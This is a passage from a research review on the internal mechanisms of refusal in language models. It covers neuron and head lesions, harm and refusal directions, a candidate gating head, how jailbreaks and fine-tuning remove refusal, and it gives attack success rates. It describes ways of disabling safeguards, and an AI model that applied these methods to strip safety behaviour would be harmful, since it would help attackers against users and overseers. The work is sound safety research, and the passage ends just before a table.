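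The effect of silencing the fifty neurons varied by harmful topic. On 7 of 17 requests about suicide, it turned an unclear reply into a definite refusal. Liu's team thinks this happened because the fifty include neurons that normally soften the model's wording. The most important of the fifty hardly mattered for these requests, which seem to rely on a partly separate set of neurons.

The average MMLU score across Herring's eight models stayed within one point of its original level, which counts against the integrator account, as a similar result did for the refusal direction. But Herring's team had excluded neurons that are highly active on nearly every text, and Zhao's team had excluded neurons that respond strongly to ordinary tasks. Such searches can show that a fairly specialised set of neurons affects refusal, but they would miss any hub that refusal also needs.

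### Differences between model families

Liu's team repeated the 50-neuron lesion in other model families. The preference for opening with a refusal fell by 61% in Qwen3-4B, by 39% in both Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, and not at all in Gemma-2-9B and a Gemma-4 model. The team concludes that refusal is concentrated in a few neurons in Qwen, spread out in Llama, and shielded in some versions of Gemma.

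Gemma-2's resistance to the lesion may come from an extra step that rescales each component's output before adding it to the residual stream. Some neurons in earlier layers carry a refusal signal, but later attention layers seem to cancel it before it reaches the output. Gemma-3 did respond to the lesion, so the difference seems to depend on the particular model's design rather than its family.

The contrast between Qwen and Llama is less secure. Part of it comes from how Liu's team picked the neurons. Silencing 50 neurons in Llama-3.2-3B lowered the refusal score by 34% when the team picked them with its own method, and by 49% when it used a more conventional one. The team also proposed a ratio that should predict how well a lesion works, based on how much of the refusal signal the last layer adds to what the stream already carries. Across 13 models, the ratio accounted for 81% of the variation.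 Yet Llama-3.2-3B had a slightly higher ratio than Qwen3-4B and still lost less of its refusal.

The results in Herring's table vary as much within model families as between them. Qwen2.5 7B lost nearly all its refusals, while Qwen2.5 3B kept more than half and was the most resistant of the eight models. Within the Qwen family, Liu's ratio was more closely related to the generation of safety training than to model size. Training may therefore matter at least as much as model family.

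Larger lesions were less selective in Llama-3.2-3B too. Silencing 50 neurons ended 5 of 12 refusals, while silencing 1,000 ended all 12 but garbled about half of the answers. Kazemi's team, however, reached an attack success rate of 98% in Llama-3.1-8B by forcing one neuron. That is a larger model, but the comparison again suggests that a behaviour can be spread over many neurons and still be easy to override from one of them. Kazemi's study didn't include any Gemma models.

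### One attention head

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) reported in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* that disabling one of Llama-2-7B-chat's 1,024 attention heads, about 0.006% of the model's parameters, raised the attack success rate from 0.04 to 0.64. In Vicuna-7B, which comes from the same base model, the rate rose from 0.27 to 0.55.

For these figures, the researchers picked the most important head separately for each request. But in Llama-2, disabling one fixed head for a whole set of requests worked about as well, raising the rate by 0.58 on one set and 0.63 on another. Disabling most other heads made hardly any difference. Disabling three heads had the greatest effect, and disabling more sometimes made the model write nonsense. Scores on five tests of reading, reasoning and general knowledge fell only a little, so the head seemed to matter mainly for refusal.

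Zhou's main intervention fell short of a lesion, however, because the head still wrote an average to the stream, with equal weight given to every position it could draw on. When the researchers shrank a head's output almost to nothing, which is closer to a lesion, the result was very different. The attack success rate rose by at most 0.03 for heads chosen to apply to a whole set of requests, and by 0.22 to 0.30 on average for heads chosen separately for each request.

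The two methods also identified almost entirely different heads. Zhou and colleagues think that flattening a head's attention keeps the head from extracting the information that marks a request as harmful, and that redundancy elsewhere in the model may hide the importance of a silenced head. It may also be that a head writing a misleading average does more harm than a head writing nothing. The main result would then partly come from bad information, as when a neuron is forced to the wrong value.

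In *Attention Is Where You Attack*, Srivastava and Panda (2026) found that removing up to 20 heads they had identified as important for safety ended at most one refusal in each of three models (Llama-3, Mistral and Gemma-2). This conflicts with Zhou's result, but the two aren't directly comparable because Srivastava and Panda used newer models, chose the heads by a different standard and silenced their output. Zhou's experiments with fixed heads also showed almost no effect from reducing output. Nobody seems to have applied both interventions to the same heads across all these models, which would show how much of the conflict comes from the method.

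Other results are also mixed. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found no single head that was necessary for refusal in one small Qwen model. But *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) found that removing selected heads weakened a model's internal signs of refusal more than removing random ones. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) also weakened refusal by silencing a small set of heads, and it proposes training that spreads refusal over more of them. These findings are compatible if several heads contribute to refusal and some models have enough of them to keep refusing when one is removed.

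Attention heads contribute unequally to refusal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that, in three models, most heads added little to the refusal signal and a small subset added much more. Some heads work against refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identified such heads in models that reason at length before answering, and silencing 3% of these heads brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%. An experiment that removes heads of both kinds could therefore show little change because the effects cancel out. It may also matter whether a head triggers refusal or only amplifies a signal from another head.

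### Refusal neurons before safety training

Some of the neurons that affect refusal seem to form before a model learns to refuse. Kazemi's team had pretrained versions of four of their Qwen3 models, from before the main safety training. In all four, the neuron they had chosen in the chat model already responded differently to harmful and harmless requests.

Training seems to have changed when these neurons become active. In three of the pretrained models, they responded to the harmful words themselves. In the chat models, they responded strongly at the end of the request, just before the answer begins. This would make sense if safety training connected an existing detector of harmful content to the decision to refuse.

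The neurons' responses to ordinary text also suggest that they served another purpose before the models learned to refuse. Across 20,000 passages, the neurons in four of the Qwen models responded strongly to sexual or age-restricted material, while the one in Llama-3.1-70B responded to descriptions of organised crime. A model needs to recognise such material to predict text about it, whether or not it has learned to refuse. So even a neuron that looks specific to refusal in tests may have other uses.

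Herring's team found similar neurons in pretrained Llama models, mostly in the last tenth of the network. Evidence from Qwen alone would be weak, because Orgad and colleagues suspect that pretrained Qwen models have already had some safety training. Silencing these neurons generally changed what the pretrained models wrote about and had little effect on whether they refused. Herring's team concludes that safety training gives an existing structure a new function.

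This comparison is limited because most of the pretrained models rarely refused in the first place. Qwen2.5-72B refused most often, and its refusal rate fell from 35% to 21% when these neurons were silenced. Silencing them may therefore affect refusal in pretrained models that already refuse some requests. *SafeEvo* (2026) makes the stronger proposal that models may contain a sparse and complete set of refusal components even before safety training.

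It is less clear which weights safety training changes to make use of these neurons. Liu's team compared the pretrained and chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B and found that the largest weight changes were all in attention layers, and that none of them affected the fifty neurons they had identified in that model. They infer that training changed attention so that it sent signals through existing neurons. But when Zhou's team replaced an aligned model's attention weights with those of its pretrained version, the model stayed almost as safe, which suggests that the changes to attention weren't essential in that model. Neither result settles the question, because the models differ and the largest weight changes aren't necessarily the ones that refusal depends on.

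### Creating refusal by changing neurons

Deleting parts of a model can also make it refuse more. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) deleted rows of weights that favoured compliance with harmful requests over refusal. Each row produces one number inside a layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, their three best methods raised the refusal rate for hateful and criminal requests to between 82% and 95%. The unmodified model refused 49% of the hateful requests and a smaller share in every other category.

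In one comparison, deleting the selected rows made the model refuse 93% of criminal requests, while deleting the same number of random rows in each layer made it refuse 26% on average. The edited model refused at most 8% of ordinary harmless requests in these two categories. But its refusal rate on harmless requests that look suspicious rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%, and its accuracy in school mathematics fell by 22 to 34 percentage points. For medical and legal requests, the researchers had to delete so many rows, about a tenth of them in some cases, that the model's general abilities collapsed.

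Two of the selection methods could both install refusal, even though the rows they chose overlapped by only 3% to 6%. Eswar and colleagues infer that refusal is redundant. They have good evidence that there are many ways to make a model refuse. But they created refusal by removing parts that favoured compliance, and a model could have many such parts while its existing refusals relied on only a few others. They say that they did not test which parts are necessary.

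Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, used training instead of deletion to add refusal to six Llama and Gemma models, and changed less than 5% of the parameters. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate rose from 42% to 84% for criminal requests, but only from 1.2% to 2.6% for harmless ones. Restricting the location of the changes made refusal more selective in this model, since training the same type of weights without that restriction gave a similar rate for criminal requests, 86%, but made the model refuse 15% of harmless ones.

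Liu's team had silenced feed-forward neurons in Gemma-2-9B, one of the six models, without affecting refusal. But when Kasliwal's team changed only weights in the model's feed-forward layers, its refusal rate for hateful requests rose from 52% to 91%. These layers can therefore produce refusal in Gemma-2.

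## Is there a gate between recognizing harm and refusing?

Pretrained models already have neurons that respond to harmful material, and safety training seems to adapt some of them for refusal. Recognizing harm and refusing could therefore be separate steps, with some part of the model connecting them. Under the gate account, this connecting part is small, and a model that lost it would still recognize a harmful request but answer it.

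There is good evidence that recognizing harm and refusing are separate steps, but the evidence for a small gate between them is more mixed. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) found an attention head that triggers later heads in each of three models, but removing it hardly changed refusal in the model where Frank tested this most carefully.

### Recognizing harm without refusing

A chat model receives the user's request followed by a few fixed tokens that mark where the request ends and the reply begins. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the activity of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models at the last token of the request and at the last of the fixed tokens.

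Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so ordinary examples can't show whether a signal tracks harm or refusal. The researchers therefore looked at the models' mistakes. When a model was about to answer a harmful request, its activity at the end of the request resembled its activity on other harmful requests. By the end of the fixed tokens that follow the request, it resembled its activity on requests it answers. Harmless requests that the models wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern.

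Zhao and colleagues found a *harmfulness direction* by taking the difference between a model's average activity at the end of harmful requests and at the end of harmless ones. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. But adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed another test to distinguish the two directions.

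In one test, models were shown a request and told to answer "Certainly" if it could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. A word of agreement, which usually goes with harmless requests, therefore meant that the model recognized harm. When the request was to make a cake, the models normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

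The researchers conclude that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement of harm. The cake example can't establish this alone, since the refusal direction might make a model say "No" to anything. A more informative example, in the slides of Zhao and colleagues, uses a dangerous request to which the model normally answers "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction changes the answer to "No", whereas a direction that represented harm would have made "Certainly" more likely. So the two directions do different things, but the refusal direction may have overridden the model's judgement without changing it. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, one of the researchers agreed that the direction's effect may be shallow, and that producing words of refusal may differ from deciding to decline.

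Refusal may also depend on only part of what a model represents about a request. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) swapped activity between 42 pairs of requests in OLMo-3-7B. Swapping more dimensions of moral content had a growing effect on the model's moral judgements, but the effect on refusal levelled off after one dimension, which represented harm. A gate with one narrow input would behave like this. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, refusals seemed to draw on broader moral content.

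### Attention layers and MLPs

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, asked which half of a layer contributes to each step. They compared the pretrained and chat versions of 18 models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. At each point in the network, they calculated how strongly the residual stream favoured a refusal:

score = log Σ exp(z_r) − log Σ exp(z_c)

Here z_r and z_c are the values that refusal words and compliance words would receive if the model had to choose its next word from the stream at that point. Suppose there is one word of each kind, with the refusal word valued at 3 and the compliance word at 1. The score is then 2. If an MLP's addition to the stream raises the refusal word's value to 5, the score becomes 4, so that MLP has contributed 2. The researchers then subtracted the average contribution on harmless requests, to leave only the response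 to harm.

In all 36 models, attention outputs distinguished harmful from harmless requests better than MLP outputs did, especially early in the network. In all 18 chat models, MLPs contributed more to refusal than attention layers did, mostly near the end of the network. Attention layers in the chat models typically removed more refusal signal than they added, which fits the earlier finding that some attention heads reduce refusal.

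Safety training increased the MLPs' contribution to refusal in every pair of models, but it didn't systematically improve the recognition of harm. The median share of the MLPs' contribution that came from the last quarter of the network rose from 23% to 64%. An intervention suggested that earlier attention layers and later MLPs work in sequence. Changing the attention layers shifted the refusal score, and resetting the later MLPs to their normal output undid much of the shift.

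These results support a path from recognizing harm to refusing, but the score could easily miss a gate. It measures how directly a component affects the choice of words, so components near the end of the network score highest. An attention head in the middle could trigger the refusal and still get a score near zero.

### A head that triggers other heads

Frank searched for a gate of this kind in Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, using 120 pairs of closely matched prompts for each. For Qwen, only one prompt in each pair touched on a subject that China censors. For example, Frank paired a question about Tiananmen Square in 1989 with one about the Berlin Wall in the same year.

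Frank first measured how much each head directly pushes the model's next word towards refusal. In Qwen, the gate head supplied less than 1% of the final signal and ranked 292nd of 1,152 heads. Other heads, mostly much later in the network, contributed far more, so a search for the heads with the largest direct effect would have missed the gate.

In the next test, Frank weakened the part of a head's activity that distinguishes sensitive prompts from ordinary ones, and measured whether the model became more likely to answer a sensitive prompt as it would answer the paired ordinary prompt. This produced a shortlist of ten heads in Qwen.

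For each head on the shortlist, Frank swapped its activity between the two prompts in a pair. Let L(s) be how unlikely the ordinary answer is after the sensitive prompt, and L(o) how unlikely it is after the ordinary one. The test gives two numbers:

necessity = [L(s) − L(s, with the head's activity from o)] / [L(s) − L(o)]

sufficiency = [L(o, with the head's activity from s) − L(o)] / [L(s) − L(o)]

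Suppose L(s) is 5 and L(o) is 3, so the gap is 2. If giving the head its ordinary activity lowers L(s) to 4.9, the drop of 0.1 is 5% of the gap, so the head's necessity is 5%. A gate should score above zero on both necessity and sufficiency, because it carries the signal and can start the response. A head that only strengthens a signal from elsewhere, which Frank calls an *amplifier*, should have some necessity but little sufficiency.

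Finally, Frank removed the gate altogether and measured the direct contributions of selected later heads. The table shows the results of the last two tests.

| Model | Necessity of the gate (%) | Sufficiency of the gate (%) | Later heads weakened by its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.13 | 0.34 | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.37 | 3.31 | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.45 | 1.34 | 2 of 3 |

The swaps had small effects, but in Qwen these are unlikely to be due to chance. When Frank randomly reversed the signs of the results 10,000 times, no reversal produced a combined score as high as the gate's. In a smaller check with 20 pairs of prompts, removing the gate weakened the later heads by 10.5% on average, compared with 3.9% for removing random heads at similar depths.

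So the head does influence later heads, but it is only one of several routes to refusal. The MLPs supplied about 23% of the direct signal in Qwen, and changing the most important one affected the model's internal measure of sensitivity more than changing the gate did. Frank screened nine more models and found candidate heads in each, but didn't test whether later heads depended on them.

### Refusal without the gate

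A change in an internal signal matters for safety only if it changes what the model writes. In an early test, Phi-4-mini refused all 30 harmful requests both before and after Frank removed the gate. Refusals fell to 18 only when Frank changed 26 heads in several layers. A similar broad intervention in Gemma-2-2B lowered refusals from 30 to 29.

An automated method counted those refusals. Frank later had people label a new set of Phi's answers without knowing which heads had been changed.

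| Heads changed in Phi-4-mini | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| The gate alone | 32 |
| Five heads in the gate's layer | 30 |
| Seven heads in one later layer | 30 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 |
| 26 heads, a mixed group | 14 |

With 33 answers per condition, the data fit anything from no effect of the gate to a loss of about 15 percentage points in refusals. They rule out a gate that nearly every refusal has to pass through. Changing ten heads across layers ended most refusals, so control of refusal in Phi seems to be spread over a modest number of heads. Changing the larger group of 26 had less effect, perhaps because it included heads that reduce refusal. However, no condition changed ten random heads for comparison, and the labels record only whether Phi refused, so its answers may not have been useful.

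Another weakness of the Qwen results is that Qwen openly refused only 9 of the 120 political prompts, by the automated count, and gave factual answers to most of the others. Its gate is therefore better evidence of how a model handles sensitive subjects than of how it refuses harmful requests.

### What kind of hub is the gate?

Frank's gate looks most like a provincial hub. It connects the detection of a sensitive request to several heads that promote refusal, and all its known links are within the refusal module. But Frank measured the gate's effect only on heads that other tests had tied to refusal, so Frank couldn't have found links to other modules. Suppose the gate had six links to refusal heads and six to heads used for arithmetic. Its participation coefficient would be 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5, which would make it a connector hub. Removing the gate and measuring the effect on heads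 used for unrelated tasks would show which kind of hub it is.

The gate may not be a hub. A hub needs unusually many or unusually important links, but Frank tested at most six later heads in each model. Random heads at similar depths also affected the later heads more than a third as much as the gate did.

The module could also cover more than harmful requests. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* found a direction shared by refusals of harmful requests and refusals due to lack of knowledge. In three models, removing the five heads that contributed most to this direction weakened it more than removing random heads did. The top contributors were near the end of the network in the Llama and Qwen models but spread over many layers in the Gemma model. If a gate feeds heads like these, losing it might also make a model decline less often when it lacks the knowledge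 to answer. The damage would still be limited, as expected from losing a provincial hub.

### Features that switch on when others are removed

A model may keep refusing after losing a part because other parts take over. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found signs of this in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used sparse autoencoders to search for sets of features whose removal made the model answer harmful requests. Across 861 requests, they identified 2,538 such features in Gemma and 110 in Llama. With these features removed, Gemma gave harmful answers to about 33% of the requests and Llama to 70%. When they instead removed equal numbers of random active features, Gemma gave five harmful answers and Llama gave none.

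Many of the features were inactive during ordinary refusals, 1,656 of them in Gemma and 77 in Llama. When the researchers removed only the active features, the share of harmful answers was much lower than when they removed all of them, at about 12% in Gemma and 43% in Llama, even though removing inactive features should make no difference. They infer that the inactive features had switched on and kept refusal going, so that it ended only when both groups were gone. Earlier work on language models named this the *hydra effect*, after the monster that grew new heads.

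Frank's results hint at the same thing. In each of the three models, one of the later heads pushed harder towards refusal after the gate was removed.

This resembles the rapid compensation in the two patients who lost a language hub during surgery, but a model with fixed weights can't keep adapting afterwards.

The dormant features may not be real backups, though. In Llama, 74% of them became active after the ablation, and about 97% of those did so at the marker that opens every text. Each position in these models can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so activity at the opening marker can't depend on the request. Massive activations also tend to occur at this first token, and the ablation may have disturbed them. If so, some of the newly active features would be side effects of that disturbance.

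Some evidence suggests that the features can promote refusal. When the researchers forced them to be active during harmless requests, Gemma described meditation as harmful or refused to discuss it, while Llama produced only broken sentences containing the word "no". This makes the evidence that the features act as a backup suggestive, but a better test would check whether the dormant features respond differently to harmful and harmless requests after the ablation.

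### How jailbreaks work when nothing is missing

A jailbreak changes only the input, so any gate is still in place. The model may fail to recognize the harm, or it may recognize the harm but produce a signal too weak to trigger refusal.

Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts generally weakened the refusal signal, while the harm signal stayed strong for some of them. A detector that uses the harm signal can therefore catch requests that the model would answer. For jailbreaks based on persuasion, such a detector was right 75% of the time in Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to spot unsafe requests.

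In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the harm and refusal signals during three kinds of successful jailbreak in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. One kind weakened the refusal signal but left the harm signal strong. Another weakened the harm signal but left the refusal signal active, and the third weakened both. So models don't always recognize the harm in a jailbreak. A simple gate also doesn't easily explain why a model would comply while its refusal signal was active. The signal may have been too weak, or the refusal direction may capture only part of what produces a refusal.

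When a model failed to recognize harm in a request, it often recognized it while writing the reply. For two of the three kinds of jailbreak, the harm and refusal signals then became about as strong as they are during other harmful replies. Chua and colleagues conclude that the refusal signal comes too late to change the model's response. But they studied only successful jailbreaks, so their sample excludes any replies that a late signal stopped. They also trained the models to activate both signals together on harmful requests, which cut the average success rate of jailbreaks by more than three quarters. This supports the idea that a weak connection between recognition and refusal is part of the problem, although the training also included examples of refusals, which may explain some of the improvement.

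Jailbreaks seem to affect some heads much more than others. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) found that successful jailbreaks of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B suppressed a group of early heads that normally respond to harmful requests, but heads in the middle layers remained active. When they suppressed eight of the early heads directly, with no jailbreak in the prompt, the attack success rate rose from 0% to over 95%. Srivastava and Panda had silenced up to 20 heads in a Llama-3 model with almost no effect, but they chose the heads differently, so which heads are removed matters more than how many.

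Yin and colleagues describe the activity in the middle layers as a refusal signal that persists even though the model complies, but it may be a harm signal. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chua's team found that the harmfulness and refusal directions nearly coincide in the middle layers and separate only later. Yin's team took its refusal direction from about the same depth in a closely related model, so its direction could represent both harmfulness and refusal. If the activity is a harm signal, the model still recognizes harm but loses the refusal signal in later layers, which would agree with Zhao's results.

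In one of Frank's experiments, the gate seems not to have detected the signal that marks requests as sensitive. When Frank disguised the form of the requests, this signal fell by 66% to 88% in the three models, which mostly stopped refusing. In Phi, the signal recovered somewhat, but in layers that come after the gate. Frank then copied the gate's activity from the undisguised version of each request into the disguised one. By an automated count, Phi's refusals rose from 0 to 58 out of 120. This is the best evidence that the gate can start a refusal, even though Phi can usually refuse without it. The same test restored no refusals in Qwen, but Qwen had rarely refused the undisguised prompts either.

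### Refusal in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them more opportunity to notice harm but doesn't necessarily make them refuse more. *When Thinking Backfires* compared four Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on and off, and all four gave harmful answers more often with it on. The rate rose from 15.4% to 22.9% in the smallest model and from 7.6% to 23.1% in the 32-billion-parameter model. Inside the smallest model, harmful and harmless requests remained easy to tell apart, but the signals for refusing and complying overlapped during the reasoning.

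*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's activity whether it would refuse, then applied it at every point in the text. In several poorly aligned reasoning models, the predicted chance of refusal stayed high through most of the reasoning and dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Better aligned models showed little or no drop. Cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and refusals more common.

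The researchers interpret this as an intention to refuse that the model suppresses at the last moment. But they trained the classifier on harmful requests that models refused and harmless requests that models answered, so it may have learned to detect harm instead of refusal. In that case, the high scores show only that the models still recognized the harm.

Weng and colleagues' results fit this alternative. In six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, harm remained detectable throughout the reasoning, but the MLPs added little refusal signal until the answer was about to begin. Their median contribution then rose to 16.8, and it was still 13.9 when the reasoning was turned off. Both studies suggest that the start of the answer is when recognition of harm either leads to refusal or fails to.

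The written reasoning can also help sustain a refusal. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) pushed the internal activity of a reasoning model based on Llama 8B towards compliance. This reversed 39% of refusals when they kept the model's original reasoning and 70% when they removed it. When the model wrote new reasoning under the same push, 94% of refusals were reversed, and the new text preserved about half of this effect after the push ended. An experimenter who ablates a component but leaves the old reasoning in place could therefore mistake the influence of the text for a backup inside the network.

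## Why does fine-tuning remove refusal so easily?

Companies often fine-tune a chat model on their own data to make it better at a particular job. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, 2023) showed that this can also remove refusal. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests with harmful answers, then tested it on 330 others. The share of replies with the worst harm rating rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Llama-2-7B-chat, the share rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.3% with 50.

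Harmless data weakened refusal too, though less. After training on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers, the share rose from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2. (The starting rates for GPT-3.5 Turbo differ because the tests used different system prompts.) In both models, refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others.

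There are three main explanations for why fine-tuning removes refusal so easily. Refusal may occupy only a few weights, it may share weights with general learning, or it may depend mostly on the first words of a reply. More than one could be true.

### Measurements on newer models

Newer open models are still vulnerable. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine methods of tampering, mostly forms of fine-tuning, on 21 models. In every model, at least one method raised the harmfulness of the answers above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, while lowering the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by at most a tenth. This included five models with extra defences against tampering. These results are worst cases from a search over many settings, so they show what a determined attacker could achieve. Ordinary fine-tuning may do much less damage.

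The damage from fine-tuning on harmless data depends heavily on the training method. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used examples from Alpaca to compare full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a much smaller set of added ones.

| Model and method | Attack success before (%) | After 100 examples (%) | After 5,000 examples (%) | MMLU before (%) | After 100 examples (%) | After 5,000 examples (%) |
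|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, full | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 68.6 | 55.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 6.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 74.3 | 69.7 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 74.3 | 74.2 | 71.7 |

After full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, Llama's MMLU score was close to chance, so its attack success rate is hard to interpret. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models trained on multiple-choice questions answered harmful requests with a single letter, and that an automated judge marked many of these replies as unsafe.

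Vishnubhotla's team used LoRA to train four models on tasks with checkable answers, such as school mathematics. Safety generally worsened early in training, then recovered. Both 8-billion-parameter models ended about as safe as they began, and only the smallest model became more harmful on average. But LoRA does not reliably preserve safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B became substantially less safe after LoRA training on school mathematics.

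Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, offer one reason why some harmless training data do more damage than others. They scored three models' responses to one set of harmful requests on a scale of harm from 1 to 5. The models scored between 1.00 and 1.13 after training on ordinary Alpaca data, between 2.08 and 2.82 after training on helpful answers to harmless requests they had tended to refuse, and about 4.6 or 4.7 after training on openly harmful examples. The harmless data had a large effect only when the model had often refused the training requests beforehand and could not learn a narrow exception for them.

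So harmless training can directly weaken refusal by teaching a model to answer requests it used to decline. This doesn't explain why 100 ordinary Alpaca examples did so much damage in Guo's experiment and so little in Wang's, though both teams tested Llama-3.1-8B. Much of the difference may come from the fine-tuning method. Wang's team used LoRA, at least in its follow-up experiments, and Guo's team also found little damage with LoRA and 100 examples.

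### Does refusal occupy only a few weights?

If refusal occupied a small region of the network, a little training could disable it by changing that region. The best-known evidence for such a region comes from *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Boyi Wei and colleagues, 2024). Removing a particular 3% of a model's weights made its safety collapse, while removing a random 3% had almost no effect, as Springer, Lee and colleagues explain in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026).

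Three per cent of a model with seven billion weights is still 210 million weights. According to *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025), Wei's team also found that freezing the critical regions during fine-tuning did not preserve refusal. Fine-tuning can therefore undermine refusal by changing other weights, even if the model can't refuse without the critical ones.

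It is also unclear why training on an unrelated task would reach these weights. A model has billions of weights, so a random change to all of them would barely move it along any particular small set of directions. (A direction here is a combination of changes to the weights, not a pattern in the model's activity.) Springer and colleagues argue that training does not stay random. Even if its first steps avoid the directions that refusal is sensitive to, the path of training can bend towards them. Under certain assumptions, they prove that early in training the loss of safety grows at least in proportion to

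λγ²t⁴

Here t is training time, λ measures how sharply safety worsens along the sensitive directions, and γ measures how strongly the path bends towards them. Doubling the training time would multiply this bound by 16, which could make a steady process look like a sudden collapse.

The researchers tested parts of this theory on two models. Safety was most sensitive to a small number of weight directions, as the theory requires. With full fine-tuning, the training sets that did more harm mostly moved the weights further along those directions. Bad medical advice and risky financial advice, which can cause misbehaviour well beyond their own topics, overlapped with those directions about as much as openly harmful data did. But the relationship did not hold for LoRA. The researchers also couldn't measure the bending itself because it would have taken too much computation, so the central step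 of the theory remains untested.

Guo and colleagues also found that refusal was sensitive to few directions. The strongest direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science questions. But this concentration may partly reflect how similarly refusals begin, which Labunets connected with the small number of refusal directions. Similar openings would make the sensitivity look concentrated regardless of where refusal is located in the network.

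*Localizing Safety Alignment* tested more directly where safety behaviour is located in a model. The researchers copied selected weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without safety training. They then tested the hybrids on 100 harmful requests that the safety-trained model had refused and the other had answered. The table shows the results for one Qwen-based pair of models.

| Weights copied from the safety-trained model | Harmful requests refused (of 100) | Harmless requests refused (of 100) |
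|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 8 | 2 |
| All MLP weights | 61 | 33 |
| All weights in the first half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| All weights in the second half | 44 | 7 |
| MLP weights in layers 8 to 11 | 13 | 1 |

The researchers filtered the harmless requests in a similar way, so the right-hand column probably overstates how often the hybrids would refuse harmless requests in general.

Most of the refusal that transferred came with the MLP weights. In a Llama-based pair of models, too, copying MLP weights restored more refusals than copying attention weights on all three sets of harmful requests. But MLPs in these models have several times as many weights as attention layers, so copying them also transfers much more of what safety training changed. The comparison therefore shows that attention weights alone are not enough, but it doesn't show that MLPs contribute more to refusal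 per weight.

The evidence for layers 8 to 11 is weaker. The researchers divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers and added them one at a time, always choosing the block that restored the most refusals. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, which is unlikely to be chance. However, in four searches they won by only one refusal out of 30 requests, and the other two were ties that the researchers broke by counting other safe answers. Results on the larger set of 100 requests also indicate that refusal does not depend on one small region alone. The best block restored 13 refusals and the next best 11. It took six of the seven blocks to reach the maximum of 64, and adding the last one lowered the total to 61.

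Guo's team locates the damage from fine-tuning elsewhere, in the last layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, refusal became 11 times as sensitive to changes in the final layer's MLP weights, compared with 1.2 times for science questions. The team also copied the residual stream after the final layer from the original model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. Copying at that point would have restored refusal wherever the damage was, because the copied activity includes the effects of every earlier layer and only the conversion into words comes after it. The restoration is therefore weak evidence that the damage is in the last layers.

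### Does refusal share its weights with general learning?

The second explanation is that any training can damage refusal because refusal and other abilities use the same weights. Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether refusal can be separated from other abilities in five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion parameters.

First they subtracted the weights of each pretrained model, W₀, from those of its safety-trained version, W_A, to get the change that post-training made. Then they found the directions in which this change was largest. If refusal has its own region of weight space, these directions are an obvious place to look for it.

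Next they trained the safety-trained model further on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, which produced a new change, Δ. They split Δ into the part that lay along the candidate safety directions and the part that did not. With P as the operation that keeps only the first part, the two resulting models are

keep: W = W_A + PΔ

filter: W = W_A + (Δ − PΔ)

The filter works like ablating the refusal direction, but it acts on a change in the weights instead of on activity, and it can remove many directions at once.

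If the candidate directions were specific to safety, keeping only those directions should preserve much of what the model learned from harmful answers and little of what it learned from mathematics. The table shows the results for Qwen-2.5 1.5B when the researchers kept the strongest quarter of the directions.

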